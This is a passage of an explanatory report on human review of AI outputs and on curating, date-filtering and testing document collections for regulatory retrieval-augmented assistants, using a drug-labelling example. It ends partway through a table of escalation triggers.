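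In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues from research on human judgment that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's errors, as these policies expect them to. The policies then make a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. They also let the agency and its supplier blame that person for the mistakes that get through. Green would instead require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to open that evidence to public scrutiny.

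PxDx fits much of this argument, although Cigna is a private company. State rules called for a doctor's involvement, and a doctor signed the refusals. A former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. The refusal that van Terheyden received carried the name of a medical director who had not designed the list or the process.

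However, blame doesn't always fall on the last person to approve a document. The judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two lawyers and none on the local counsel, although he had accepted responsibility. At Sullivan & Cromwell, a senior partner took responsibility. By contrast, ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that a bankruptcy judge in Alabama reprimanded an individual lawyer but did not sanction the firm, Gordon Rees, which had voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in attorney fees. Lawyers may also be unusual, since a partner has real control over how a filing gets written, while a specialist with a fixed queue has very little control over the assistant.

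### Does every output need a reviewer?

Some financial supervisors doubt that having a person in each loop is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. These remarks don't change any legal duty to have a person review decisions. A bank might make one senior manager answerable for all the errors its drafting tool lets through. That manager could pay for a better corpus or a shorter review queue, which an individual reviewer usually can't.

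Overall accountability can become symbolic too. An executive who receives only a monthly count of approvals knows less about the errors than the specialist. Chaturvedi and colleagues make a similar point about governance committees, which can meet regularly but have no record of ever changing a decision to deploy a system.

The best reply to Green and Elish is that their arguments count only against unsupported review. Reviews lasting 1.2 seconds are not evidence that a doctor who opens the file is useless. Removing the reviewer would also remove a point at which people can challenge the decision. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. The lawsuit against Cigna likewise alleges that the company evaded the legal duty to have a physician review each claim. Neither the regulator nor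 the plaintiffs could have made this objection without a requirement for human review.

The reply that review needs support works only if the organisation is willing to pay for that support. The drug company would need ten specialists to review 300 answers a day properly. If it employs one, a patient can still buy the misprinted carton. Even support may not be enough. The physicians who missed about two-thirds of the errors in draft replies had relevant training, the patient's own message and full power to edit.

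Someone other than the pre-release reviewer can also challenge an output. Van Terheyden got his money through an outside reviewer, months after the first doctor had signed. But an appeal depends on someone noticing a problem and having the patience to pursue it. A patient who receives a bill knows that the insurer refused to pay, whereas a planner who receives two warnings has no reason to suspect that a third is missing. An omission in the labelling answer would therefore probably never lead to an appeal.

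Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that review before release may not be possible for some systems that take actions, because the system may complete an action before anyone can review it. They propose that people authorise such a system's actions in advance and limit how many it can take.

Symbolic review can be worse than none. The planner ordered the cartons because a specialist had approved the answer. If the company had marked it "not reviewed", he might have opened Country B's current guideline himself. Chaturvedi and colleagues call for criteria for assigning outputs to different kinds of review, so that the expected volume matches what reviewers can handle. Where the law allows it, a drug company with one specialist could have her check the 30 answers a day in which a missing warning would be most dangerous, and label the other 270 as unreviewed.

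## How can experts decide which documents the system may rely on?

A specialist who can check only 30 of 300 answers a day can improve the other 270 by controlling the documents behind them. Corpus curation means choosing those documents, recording where and when each one applies, and withdrawing it when it lapses. A single review of a source serves every answer that draws on it. Checking forty answers about Country B at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours, and the specialist could miss the driving warning every time. Recording that the 2021 guideline has lapsed takes a few minutes, and a person has to do it because models often fail to detect that a text is out of date.

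### What a curator decides and records

The curator first writes down the scope, such as "carton labelling for our tablets in Countries A and B". Without a written scope, nobody can tell whether a missing document was left out by mistake or on purpose.

Experts next decide which sources have the authority to settle those questions. A consultant's summary of an agency's guideline may be accurate today, but the agency won't withdraw the summary when the guideline changes. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for a tool to help operators of a particle detector at CERN, restricts the corpus to sources that the operators already use officially. Under this plan, experts would give each document a type and a validity interval, retire it or mark it obsolete when a new procedure replaces it, and log every change to the corpus.

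Each document then needs a record of its issuer, jurisdiction, status, effective date and any document that replaces it. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a working system that stores most of these details, records the subject being regulated, and links successive versions. It also splits documents between articles so that one passage doesn't mix rules with different effective dates. Titles are a poor substitute for these records because many official documents have nearly identical titles.

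The newest text is often not the one in force. Mondaq's *New EU Sample Retention Rules Coming Up For Veterinary Medicines* (2026) describes a 2025 regulation on manufacturing veterinary medicines that applied only from 16 July 2026, with the older rules in force until then. Drafts cause the same problem. The European Commission's chapter on manufacturing documentation dates from January 2011 but has a draft replacement, and GMP Publishing gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the revision. A curator can add the draft to the system so that staff can prepare for it, but has to mark it as a draft.

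The replacement field is the hardest to keep accurate, because the information it needs arrives later, in a different document. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an FDA drug approval that a recall overrides. A search about the approval finds the approval easily but ranks the recall low, because the recall uses different vocabulary. If a curator links the two, the search doesn't have to find the connection. But the approval is already in the corpus when the recall arrives, so someone has to go back and change the approval's record.

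Each document should have a named owner who is likely to hear when it changes. For Country B's guideline, that is the regulatory specialist, not the IT department. Each document should also have a review date in case the owner misses a change. PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, the draft revision of the documentation rules, would require medicine manufacturers to define who owns data throughout its life, review master documents regularly and retire data in a controlled way. The draft doesn't mention retrieval corpora, but a company could apply the same controls to them.

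A document withdrawn from current answers should still be kept. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) explains that a court judging a doctor's negligence may need the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment, and an assistant that has only the latest sources would apply knowledge the doctor could not have had. The drug company likewise needs the 2021 guideline to defend a carton it sold in 2022.

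### Replacing Country B's guideline

Suppose Country B published its new guideline on 1 June 2025 and applies it to cartons released for sale from 1 October 2025. The drug company's curator does not learn of it until 12 January 2026. She adds the new guideline and corrects the record of the old one.

| Field | 2021 guideline, old record | 2021 guideline, corrected | 2025 guideline, new record |
|---|---|---|---|
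| Issuer and jurisdiction | Medicines agency, Country B | Medicines agency, Country B | Medicines agency, Country B |
| Subject | Outer cartons | Outer cartons | Outer cartons |
| Status | In force | Replaced | In force |
| Applies to cartons released from | 1 March 2021 | 1 March 2021 | 1 October 2025 |
| Applies to cartons released until | Blank | 30 September 2025 | Blank |
| Replacement | Blank | Replaced by the 2025 guideline | Replaces the 2021 guideline |
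| Owner | Blank | Labelling specialist, Country B | Labelling specialist, Country B |
| Next review | Blank | None | 12 July 2026 |

Next she looks up the 40 approved answers that cite the 2021 guideline. Say 15 concern cartons released before 1 October. These answers were right for their purpose, so she leaves them in the archive and marks them as unsuitable for reuse. The other 25 concern later cartons, and the specialist has to reopen them all, starting with those about cartons not yet on the market. She groups the answers by the carton's release date rather than the answer's approval date, so an answer approved in September about a carton due for release in November needs reopening too.

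The packaging planner's answer is one of the 25. The planner has already ordered cartons from the old version, so adding the driving warning to the stored text isn't enough. The specialist also has to tell him, and the company has to find out where the cartons are.

A search by citation will miss some affected answers. For example, an internal procedure on carton design may repeat the 2021 list of warnings, and an answer that cites only the procedure would have the same error. The curator therefore also searches by topic for answers about Country B's cartons, and asks the procedure's owner to revise it. She then corrects the expected answers in the company's set of 200 test questions wherever the new guideline changes them, and reruns those questions. A few questions about Country A are also worth rerunning, in case the new document has started to appear in answers where it doesn't belong.

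Regulators sometimes publish material that maps old requirements to new ones, which a curator could use to find the answers that depend on each altered clause. The European Commission did this when the new veterinary rules took effect, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. Even small changes in wording can matter. Under the new rules, requirements that guidance had expressed with "should" became law with "shall", so an approved answer that called one of those steps "recommended" would now be wrong even if the step itself was the same.

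### What the FDA's selection could hide

In *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI*, Proestel, Jeng and colleagues (2025) tested a RAG tool for the FDA's clinical reviewers. The FDA has published more than 2,700 guidance documents, but specialists excluded eleven topics that these reviewers rarely need, including manufacturing practice, imports and user fees. The tool could search the remaining 711 documents. The specialists lacked the time and money to test every one, so they chose 112 for testing that apply across clinical disciplines and left out guidance on particular diseases or populations.

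For each document, the team recorded the title, issue date, responsible FDA organisation, topic, status and product type, but listed no field for an effective date or a replacement. The collection included both draft and final guidance, and the expected answer to one of the published test questions comes from a draft issued in 2005. A curator would want to know whether that draft still reflected the agency's position.

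An analyst wrote the questions and expected answers from the documents. Three clinicians independently put each of the tool's responses into one of four categories and then agreed on a final score. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, produced these results on 112 questions:

| Category | Responses |
|---|---|
| Correct, with helpful additional information | 38 (33.9%) |
| Correct | 40 (35.7%) |
| Partly correct, or correct with unhelpful additions or poor grammar | 19 (17.0%) |
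| Some incorrect information, or nothing relevant | 15 (13.4%) |

The clinicians' independent scores agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.552. The last category also combines irrelevant responses, which a reviewer can easily spot, with false statements that a reviewer may miss.

Proestel and colleagues traced the cause of each of the 15 worst responses. In eight, the tool had found the wrong document or the wrong section, and in three it had misread a table in a PDF. Three had confusing wording, and one was a hallucination. So at least 11 of the 15 went wrong before the model began to write. Before admitting a document, a curator should check the text that the software extracts from it, especially the tables.

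The exclusions made sense for clinical reviewers, but they would be dangerous if other people used the tool. Purolea, the homeopathic drug maker that didn't know it had to validate its processes, needed guidance on manufacturing practice. A tool restricted to these 711 documents might have given it a fluent answer based on clinical guidance, with no sign that the manufacturing guidance was missing.

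The test could not have revealed a gap like this, because the analyst took every question from a document already in the collection. It also could not reliably detect outdated guidance, since the expected answers would have been outdated too. The results may also be too optimistic for the untested documents. Guidance on related diseases probably contains many similar passages, and Proestel and colleagues expect more confusion over terms in a larger collection. The tool had already confused safety reports from before a drug's approval with those from after it.

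Questions written from documents can also differ from the ones people ask at work. In *RegGuard* (2026), a study of a compliance assistant for pharmaceutical companies, GPT-4 wrote the test questions from regulatory documents, and human reviewers rated their relevance to real compliance needs at only 2.89 out of 5. *FDARxBench* (2026), a test on drug labels, had FDA assessors judge whether questions were relevant to their work, while computer scientists and biomedical data scientists checked the answers against the labels. An organisation with few experts could divide the work this way if checking the answers requires only careful reading.

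### ContextNest's tests and promises

A corpus record is of little use to an auditor if anyone can change it unnoticed. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of controls between an organisation's documents and the search tool. Each document is either a draft or published, and the AI can read only published ones. In "governed" mode, a reviewer other than the author has to approve a document before publication. This mode is off by default, and unless the organisation switches it on, a new document becomes available to the AI as soon as its author creates it.

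To make tampering detectable, the software computes a short code for each version, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the text. A second code combines that hash with the editor's name, the time, the version number and the previous version's code. If someone edits an old version, the codes stored for that version and all later ones no longer match the recalculated codes. Each time someone publishes a document, the software also records which version of every document is current. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct the corpus as it stood when the planner asked his question.

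Sulpovar and colleagues have tested only part of this. Their main experiment used a small artificial collection of company documents, six of which had an outdated version that contradicted the current one. A model answered 30 questions about the contradictions. It got 97% right when ContextNest selected documents by their tags, 93% with a keyword search that included the old versions, and 90% with a keyword search of current documents only.

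These figures differ by one or two questions. The keyword search did slightly better with the outdated documents than without them, so the experiment doesn't show that removing them improved accuracy overall. In one clear case of the problem, however, the model confidently described a superseded technical standard. ContextNest also had an advantage because its tags matched the question, such as "incident" for a question about incidents. In an earlier test of ten questions with no outdated documents, ContextNest scored 80% and the keyword search 90%.

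A second experiment ran each of 50 questions 20 times. ContextNest and an ordinary keyword search each returned the same documents every time a question was repeated. A search by similarity of meaning gave varying results for 40 of the questions, under settings chosen to expose such variation. Repeatable results help an auditor, but ContextNest's were no more repeatable than those of keyword search.

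Sulpovar and colleagues plan to test tamper detection and to simulate a corpus that changes over 30 days, but they have not yet done either. They acknowledge that someone with write access could alter both the documents and the codes, so an auditor would want a copy of the codes stored elsewhere. They leave out the case in which an approver publishes false information. Sulpovar has a financial interest in PromptOwl, which develops the software.

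For regulatory work, the design would also need to record the date on which a rule takes effect. Its example document has fields for status and version but none for this date, and the software uses the latest published version by default. If the curator had published Country B's new guideline in June 2025 as a new version of the old one, the assistant would have started applying it four months early. If she had filed it as a separate document, both guidelines would have counted as current.

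### Checking a claim of expert curation

Organisations may buy a curated collection instead of building one, but they must then judge the supplier's claims about it. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical model trained on exam-style questions with worked reasoning. It reports that 160 physicians reviewed the material over two months, and that at least two licensed clinicians approved each of the 311,088 retained items. If those physicians gave all the approvals, each gave an average of almost 3,900 or more in that time. This was training data, not a retrieval corpus, but buyers can do the same calculation for any collection that experts are said to have checked.

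At two approvals per item, the physicians gave 622,176 approvals, an average of about 3,889 each. If they shared the work equally and worked 22 days a month, each gave about 88 approvals a day. An eight-hour day would allow nearly five and a half minutes per approval, which is feasible for short questions. But if they had only two hours a day alongside their clinical jobs, they had about 80 seconds per approval. Ding and colleagues don't report the hours. The estimate also leaves out the time spent on rejected items and on rewriting the 16% that needed changes.

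Ding and colleagues' description of their method suggests that the second approval may have meant less than it seems. Physicians first checked the question and answer, and licensed experts then scored the reasoning on five criteria. If different people did these two passes, each item had two approvals, but perhaps only one person examined the reasoning. They describe independent evaluation by at least two clinicians only for the 6.4% of items that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had failed to answer in five attempts. If only those items had a second approval, the load falls to about 47 a day. The team also accepted work in batches when a sample showed that at least 95% of the items were satisfactory, so a set this large could contain thousands of flawed items.

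Forty-seven percent of the reviewers were first- or second-year residents. They may have been able to check exam questions, but a buyer who reads "160 physicians" might assume they had more experience.

Some reported results are also hard to reconcile. Ding and colleagues report that about 94% of items scored 1 for reasoning structure and completeness, and conclude that these were the main weaknesses. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 2, but their annotation guide defines only 0 and 1 for these two criteria, with 1 meaning coherent or complete. If the guide is right, the physicians gave nearly every item full marks on both. A buyer should ask for the reviewers' hours, how many people read each part and how often they disagreed.

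### When the curator is wrong

A curator who enters the wrong end date for a valid guideline can remove it from every answer, whereas a reviewer who misreads a rule spoils only one. Approval by a second person, as in ContextNest's governed mode, should catch some curation errors.

A second approver is less likely to help when experts disagree about what a rule means. If a curator admits only the interpretation she prefers, the assistant will present it as settled, and readers won't know that another expert disagrees. When the disagreement is serious, the corpus should include both views and a note explaining which one the company follows and why.

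The corpus will also go out of date. The drug company's assistant gave outdated answers for more than three months after Country B's new rule took effect. A review every six months limits such a delay to about six months, if the reviewer notices the change, but that is far too slow for a safety recall. Owners need alerts from the issuing agencies as well as review dates.

Missing documents are the hardest problem, because the record can look complete without them. Suppose Country B's driving warning had come from a road safety law instead of the medicines agency's guideline. The curator could follow the agency closely and keep every date correct, and the assistant would still leave out the warning. Users can help find gaps if the company shows them what the corpus covers and excludes, and the curator can study questions for which the search found little. It may also help to ask an outside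 specialist, before she sees the corpus, to list the sources she would expect, which might include the transport ministry.

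## How should retrieval be designed so that answers are current and can be checked?

The search has to select passages by where and when they apply as well as by topic. Because the drug company keeps Country B's 2021 guideline to defend old cartons, the search can still return it unless the search uses the end date in the corpus. The results also have to include enough detail for the reviewer to check the selection.

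### How similarity search picks passages

A typical RAG system selects passages in four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, *q*, and the software compares it with the vector of each passage, *d*.
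4. The software passes the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five or ten, to the language model.

The usual score in step 3 is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

This calculation doesn't account for whether a rule is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a period from 30 to 60 days. Both versions score almost the same against a question about the period, since the question contains neither number. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), someone asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a software platform. The search returns passages on three versions, including a later one in which the function is marked as deprecated, so the model can easily report the wrong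 status.

*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured embedding similarity in its artificial collection of laws, company policies, university rules and terms of service. Versions of the same rule had an average similarity of 0.61 to 0.73, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for candidate documents in five earlier test sets. Like embedding search, keyword search has trouble telling versions apart, because successive versions share most of their words.

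Parallel rules from two countries cause a similar problem. The two guidelines may describe carton warnings in nearly the same words and name the country only on the title page. Once the software has split the documents, the passage about warnings may not name the country.

In *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025) matched descriptions of 105 medical devices with Chinese and American standards. Ranking by similarity alone put a correct standard first for 27% of devices. A fuller system, in which a language model also judged whether each standard applied, put one first for 72%. But the scoring software removed the year from each standard's number, so an outdated edition would have counted as correct.

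### One question with and without a date filter

Suppose the planner asked his question in September 2025 about a carton due for release on 10 November. In January 2026, after the curator has corrected the records, the specialist reruns the Country B half of the question. The assistant passes the two best passages to the model. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

| Passage | Similarity | Applies to cartons released | Rank without filters | Rank with country and date filters |
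|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country B, 2021 guideline | 0.86 | 1 March 2021 to 30 September 2025 | 1 | Removed |
| Country A, current guideline | 0.85 | From 1 January 2024 | 2 | Removed |
| Country B, 2025 guideline | 0.84 | From 1 October 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| Company procedure on Country B's cartons | 0.79 | From 1 June 2022 | 4 | 2 |

Without filters, the model receives the 2021 guideline and a guideline for the wrong country, but not the driving warning. With filters, it receives the 2025 guideline and the company procedure. If the procedure's owner hasn't revised it yet, the procedure still contains the old list, so the model receives one list with three warnings and another with two. The curator should suspend the procedure until the owner has corrected it.

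The filter also needs the right date, which is the date the carton is released. If the assistant used the date of the original question, it would keep the 2021 guideline and remove the correct one. The date of the rerun, January 2026, works here but would fail for someone investigating a carton released in August 2025. The planner's question contains no date, so the assistant has to ask him when the company will release the carton. Before the curator filled in the 2021 guideline's end date, even a filter set to 10 November would have let that guideline through.

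### How much do date filters help?

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested date-filtered retrieval on German statutes. Each of its 312 questions describes events on a stated date, and the correct answer depends on the version of the law that applied then. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant emails an objection to a termination notice. The objection is valid because, from 1 January, the law no longer required a signed letter.

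The software reads the date from the question and discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The model identifies the relevant statute, and the search gives the model the closest remaining provisions. The table shows how often each model's answer had a fully correct outcome.

| Model and questions | No documents | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
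| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after its training | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after its training | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law applies | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law applies | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law applies | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

Web search helped less, and unevenly. On questions that required older law, it worked considerably better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of the law.

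The table doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because unfiltered retrieval would also have supplied legal text. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some of the questions, but they give no figure. Many questions also have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can guess correctly. With filtered retrieval, only about half of the answers on recent changes in the law had fully correct reasoning.

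Nam and colleagues found that a date filter can make retrieval worse. They tested several methods on Korean questions and scored each from 0 to 1 by how near the top it ranked the right documents. Plain keyword search scored 0.21. Adding a filter that removed documents with incompatible dates lowered the score to 0.17, but the same kind of filter with perfect date information raised it to 0.33. The drop probably occurred because a strict filter discards the right document whenever it gets a date wrong. Some questions involved exceptions, such as students who may still follow the graduation rules from the year they enrolled.

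Their own method adjusts the ranking and doesn't exclude documents for having the wrong validity period:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × date fit

Date fit is high when the question's date falls within the passage's period of validity, and it declines as the date gets further outside that period. The weight α, between 0 and 1, increases when the question names a specific date. This method scored 0.28, better than the imperfect filter and worse than the perfect one. The questions and documents were all artificial, so the exact scores may not hold for real regulations.

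A company with expert-checked dates can therefore justify a strict filter. If many dates are missing or come from unchecked software, lowering a document's rank is safer than removing it, as long as the reviewer can see that its date is uncertain.

### A system that filters first and can refuse

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* describes DeepKnown, a commercial system for staff at Chinese public-service counters and hotlines. It has run in its present form since January 2026, and by mid-April it was handling about 100,000 calls per workday. A typical question might be whether a firm qualifies for a subsidy, which can depend on the city, the year and the kind of applicant.

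When a document enters the system, a model extracts details such as its issuer, dates and scope, and people review the results. The system then handles a question as follows:

1. It finds candidate passages and removes those from the wrong version, place, period or class of applicant. It applies a filter only if it extracted the relevant detail with enough confidence. Otherwise, the detail affects only the ranking.
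2. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order.
3. It tests whether the remaining evidence satisfies the question's version and scope requirements. This test is separate from the model that writes the answer, because models often misjudge whether they have enough information.
4. If the evidence passes, the model writes an answer from those passages alone and marks the clause behind each statement. If not, the system declines to answer and states what information is missing.

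The developers chose strict filters because a document from a neighbouring city can match a question so closely that it ranks above the right one even after a penalty. They accept that an extraction error may make these filters exclude the correct document. Relaxing the filters reduces this risk but could let in a document from the wrong place or period, so a reviewer should be able to see which filter the system relaxed.

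The evidence test can't detect when a document is missing from the corpus, so an answer can pass the test and still leave out a warning.

### The 200-question comparison

The developers compared DeepKnown with Gemini File Search, a Google service that lets a customer upload documents and ask questions. Both systems received about 73,000 documents and the same 200 questions. Each question had a known source document and a list of points that a correct answer should contain.

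Answers that were empty or had no citation scored zero. GPT-5.5 scored the first 1,500 characters of each remaining answer, without a label naming the system, by the share of expected points covered. DeepKnown averaged 97.7 out of 100 and Gemini File Search averaged 88.1, a difference of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8).

DeepKnown's lead over Gemini File Search was largest on 13 questions that the documents only partly answered, where a good answer had to identify which part lacked support. The scores on these were 92.3 and 73.1, though 13 questions are too few for a precise estimate. On 106 simple questions, the scores were 99.0 and 91.1.

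Gemini File Search scored zero on 15 questions. It returned nothing for six and gave no citation for two. A reviewer would notice these eight failures at once, and they account for up to 4 points of the gap. The other seven answers were wrong but cited an average of 13 documents each. One gave a district's allowance for new doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan when the source set it at 200,000. Another cited 35 documents and gave county figures instead of a city's housing targets, which looks like an error of scope.

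These results are encouraging, but the company tested its own product on questions it had written with AI assistance. The two systems used different models and search indexes, and the developers did not add version or scope rules to Google's service, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DeepKnown's filters. Because the judge gave credit for expected points, an answer with an invented extra sentence, like the one about English cartons, could presumably still get full marks.

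The comparison also didn't test whether DeepKnown could refuse a question outright. The developers drew the 200 questions from the 420 answerable ones in a set of 460, which left out the 40 unanswerable questions that would have been a natural test of refusal.

### Finding the right part of a long document

A search can find the right version of a document and still miss the relevant paragraph. For example, a labelling guideline might list the warnings in its main text and put an exception for low-strength tablets in an appendix. *RegGuard*, the compliance assistant developed with Roche, addresses this by joining related passages that are far apart in the same document. A second model, called a reranker, then reads the question together with each candidate passage and sorts the passages by relevance.

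With 15 passages retrieved per question, these two changes raised the share of questions for which the search found the right file from 60% to 80%. The passages supported 93% of the factual statements in the answers, up from 85%. Oddly, with ordinary splitting and no reranker, the search reportedly found the right file for 69% of questions when it retrieved three passages but only 60% when it retrieved 15. Retrieving more passages shouldn't make the search lose a file it had already found.

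*RegGuard* also provides little evidence about outdated rules, because the team tested it on a single snapshot of Roche's files. The reranker was not specifically trained to distinguish a current rule from its predecessor, since the wrong passages in its training data came from unrelated files or other parts of the same document.

In a study of international radio rules, giving the model selected passages improved its accuracy much more than giving it whole documents, though whole documents are simpler to supply. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, 59.6% with full documents in the prompt and 70.9% with selected passages (El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*). Newer models may cope better with long documents. The questions were also machine-written, and people removed only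 the obviously illogical ones.

With the best settings, the search found adequate passages for 97% of the radio questions, by a fairly lenient measure of text overlap. Only 70.9% of the answers were correct, so better search alone probably would not fix most of the remaining errors. El Kassimi and colleagues also suggest that users can keep the system valid simply by indexing each new edition of the rules. The index would then contain both old and new editions, and without a date filter the search could return either.

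### What the reviewer needs beside each claim

A list of sources at the end of an answer leaves the reviewer to work out which source supports which sentence. For the driving warning, the labelling specialist should see:

- the sentence in the guideline that requires the warning, highlighted within its paragraph;
- the page and section, with a link that opens the document there;
- the issuer and version, such as "Country B medicines agency, 2025 guideline";
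- the dates between which the rule applies, and the carton release date that the search used.

The release date lets the reviewer catch a mistake that she would miss if she checked only whether the quotation was exact. If the screen shows that the assistant searched for rules in force in September, she can see why it found only two warnings.

Bayer and Roche use part of this design to extract details from old animal study reports, such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. Each extracted value comes with the exact supporting text, its page number and its section name (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026, *From archive to resource*). Bayer's system also searches only the report in question, so it can't retrieve a similar passage from another study.

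Seeing the passage the model relied on helps curators work out why an answer is wrong. If the passage came from a section that didn't contain the information, the cause was often an earlier processing step, such as one that had dropped the title page. If the model used the right section but drew the wrong conclusion, the team worked with experts to refine the model's instructions. Without the passage, a curator would see only a wrong value and might rewrite the instructions even though the problem was a missing title page.

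Extraction at Bayer took 1.6 minutes per study, excluding human checking, compared with 25 minutes by hand. The workflow doesn't attach a version or validity dates to each value. That matters less for a finished study report than for a guideline that an agency will replace.

### Why a real citation can fail to support its sentence

A citation can lead to a real passage that does not support the claim. Roche's system gave Mauritius as the supplier of the animals because a report mentioned "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys", a phrase that described the monkeys' geographic origin. The system also mixed up drugs used for anaesthesia and drugs used for euthanasia when a report listed them together.

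In other cases, the model reads a passage correctly but applies it to something the passage doesn't govern. Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, used a RAG system to check drug labels against FDA guidance. The system flagged the label for the arthritis drug Humira for omitting children's assent and parents' permission. Those requirements apply to clinical trials in children, not to drug labels. The researchers had included trial guidance in the collection and told the system to check the label against it, so a better reading of the passage would not have been enough to prevent the error. A metadata field recording what each document regulates could have kept the trial guidance out.

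Waikar and colleagues checked the system's criticisms of two drug labels against the source documents and found mixed results, including errors. The system's summary of a tuberculosis trial protocol left out the primary endpoint, the main measurement used to judge the treatment, yet automated metrics rated the summary 100% for relevance and 95% for faithfulness to the source. GPT-4o without the retrieval system flagged some problems in the trial's statistical plan that the retrieval system missed, perhaps because the retrieval system had access to only one family of guidance. The pilot was small, covering five marketed drugs and one trial protocol.

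*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* reports that a Stanford audit of commercial legal research tools, published in 2025, found substantial hallucination even in tools that cited their sources. The German statute tests, which are more recent, show that date-filtered retrieval improves answers, but they don't cover commercial products.

Software can do part of the check by confirming that the quoted words appear on the cited page. The reviewer must still decide whether the passage supports the whole sentence, including any condition or exception. The assistant should also display the guideline's full list of warnings beside its own, so that the specialist can check line by line for any that are missing.

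### How experts can write the tests

A useful retrieval test pairs the document known to govern the answer with a plausible wrong one. Experts can start from a rule that has changed, choose facts for which the old and new versions give different answers, and record which version applies. Prior and colleagues used a model to draft such questions, and legal experts rejected 385 of the 697 drafts. In some rejected drafts, the change was only editorial or both versions led to the same result, so a system could have passed while using the wrong law. Others contained legal errors or combined several questions.

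For the drug company, a small set might look like this:

| Question | Governing document | Trap | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which warnings go on a carton released in Country B on 30 September 2025? | Country B, 2021 guideline | The 2025 guideline | Two warnings |
| And on a carton released there on 1 October 2025? | Country B, 2025 guideline | The 2021 guideline | Three warnings, including driving |
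| And in Country A on the same day? | Country A, current guideline | Country B's similar wording | Country A's three warnings |
| Which warnings does Country B require, with no release date given? | Depends on the date | Either guideline | Ask for the release date |
| Which warnings go on the carton and in the leaflet in Country B from 1 October 2025? | 2025 guideline, for the carton only | Using the carton list for the leaflet | Answer for the carton; say that the corpus doesn't cover the leaflet |
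| Which warnings does Country C require? | None in the corpus | Guidelines for Countries A and B | Decline and say that Country C is missing |

For each question, the company should record whether the search returned the governing passage, whether it also returned the trap, and whether the answer was right. An answer can be right by luck even when the search has failed. The scoring must also keep each document's version, unlike the medical-device test that discarded the year.

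Bayer and Roche tested questions without an answer, which are easy to neglect, by marking some details as absent from a report and counting any value the model supplied for them as an error. Anaesthesia was one of the weakest fields at both companies. On Bayer's main set, only 32.5% of the anaesthesia methods its system extracted were correct, and many reports never stated a method.

The company should also count unnecessary refusals, because a system that declines every question would pass the Country C test. Even with date-filtered retrieval, ChatGPT-5.2 declined 20 of the 84 German questions that depended on several provisions. All of these had an answer in the law, but the search may not have found every provision needed. A refusal was unnecessary if the search had found them all, but if one was missing, the model was right to refuse and the search needs to be improved.

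## Which outputs should go to an expert, and how should cases be escalated?

Better retrieval reduces wrong answers, but a company with one specialist still has to decide which 30 of the day's 300 answers she reads. The most dependable selection rules use facts that software can check without the model, such as whether an answer concerns patient warnings or whether an agency has just changed the relevant guideline. The model's confidence, agreement between repeated answers and a second model's assessment can supplement these rules, but they tend to miss errors that the model makes consistently and with high confidence.

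### Six triggers and one wrong answer

A trigger is a sign that sends an output to an expert. The table shows how six triggers would have handled the packaging planner's answer, which lacked the driving warning and contained an invented sentence about English cartons. It assumes that the corpus still listed Country B's 2021 guideline as current.

| Trigger | How the system detects it | Would it have flagged the planner's answer? |
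|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | The subject of the question, such as patient warnings | Yes, along with every other answer about warnings |
| Novelty | A new product or country, or a recent change in the rules | Only if someone had logged the 2025 guideline |
| Conflicting or missing sources | The passages disagree, or the search finds too little | No, because nothing in the corpus contradicted the old guideline |
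| Low confidence | The model states a score, or software calculates one | Probably not, because the list of warnings matched its source |
| Disagreement between samples | Software asks the same question several times and compares the answers | Perhaps for the sentence about English, but not for the missing warning |
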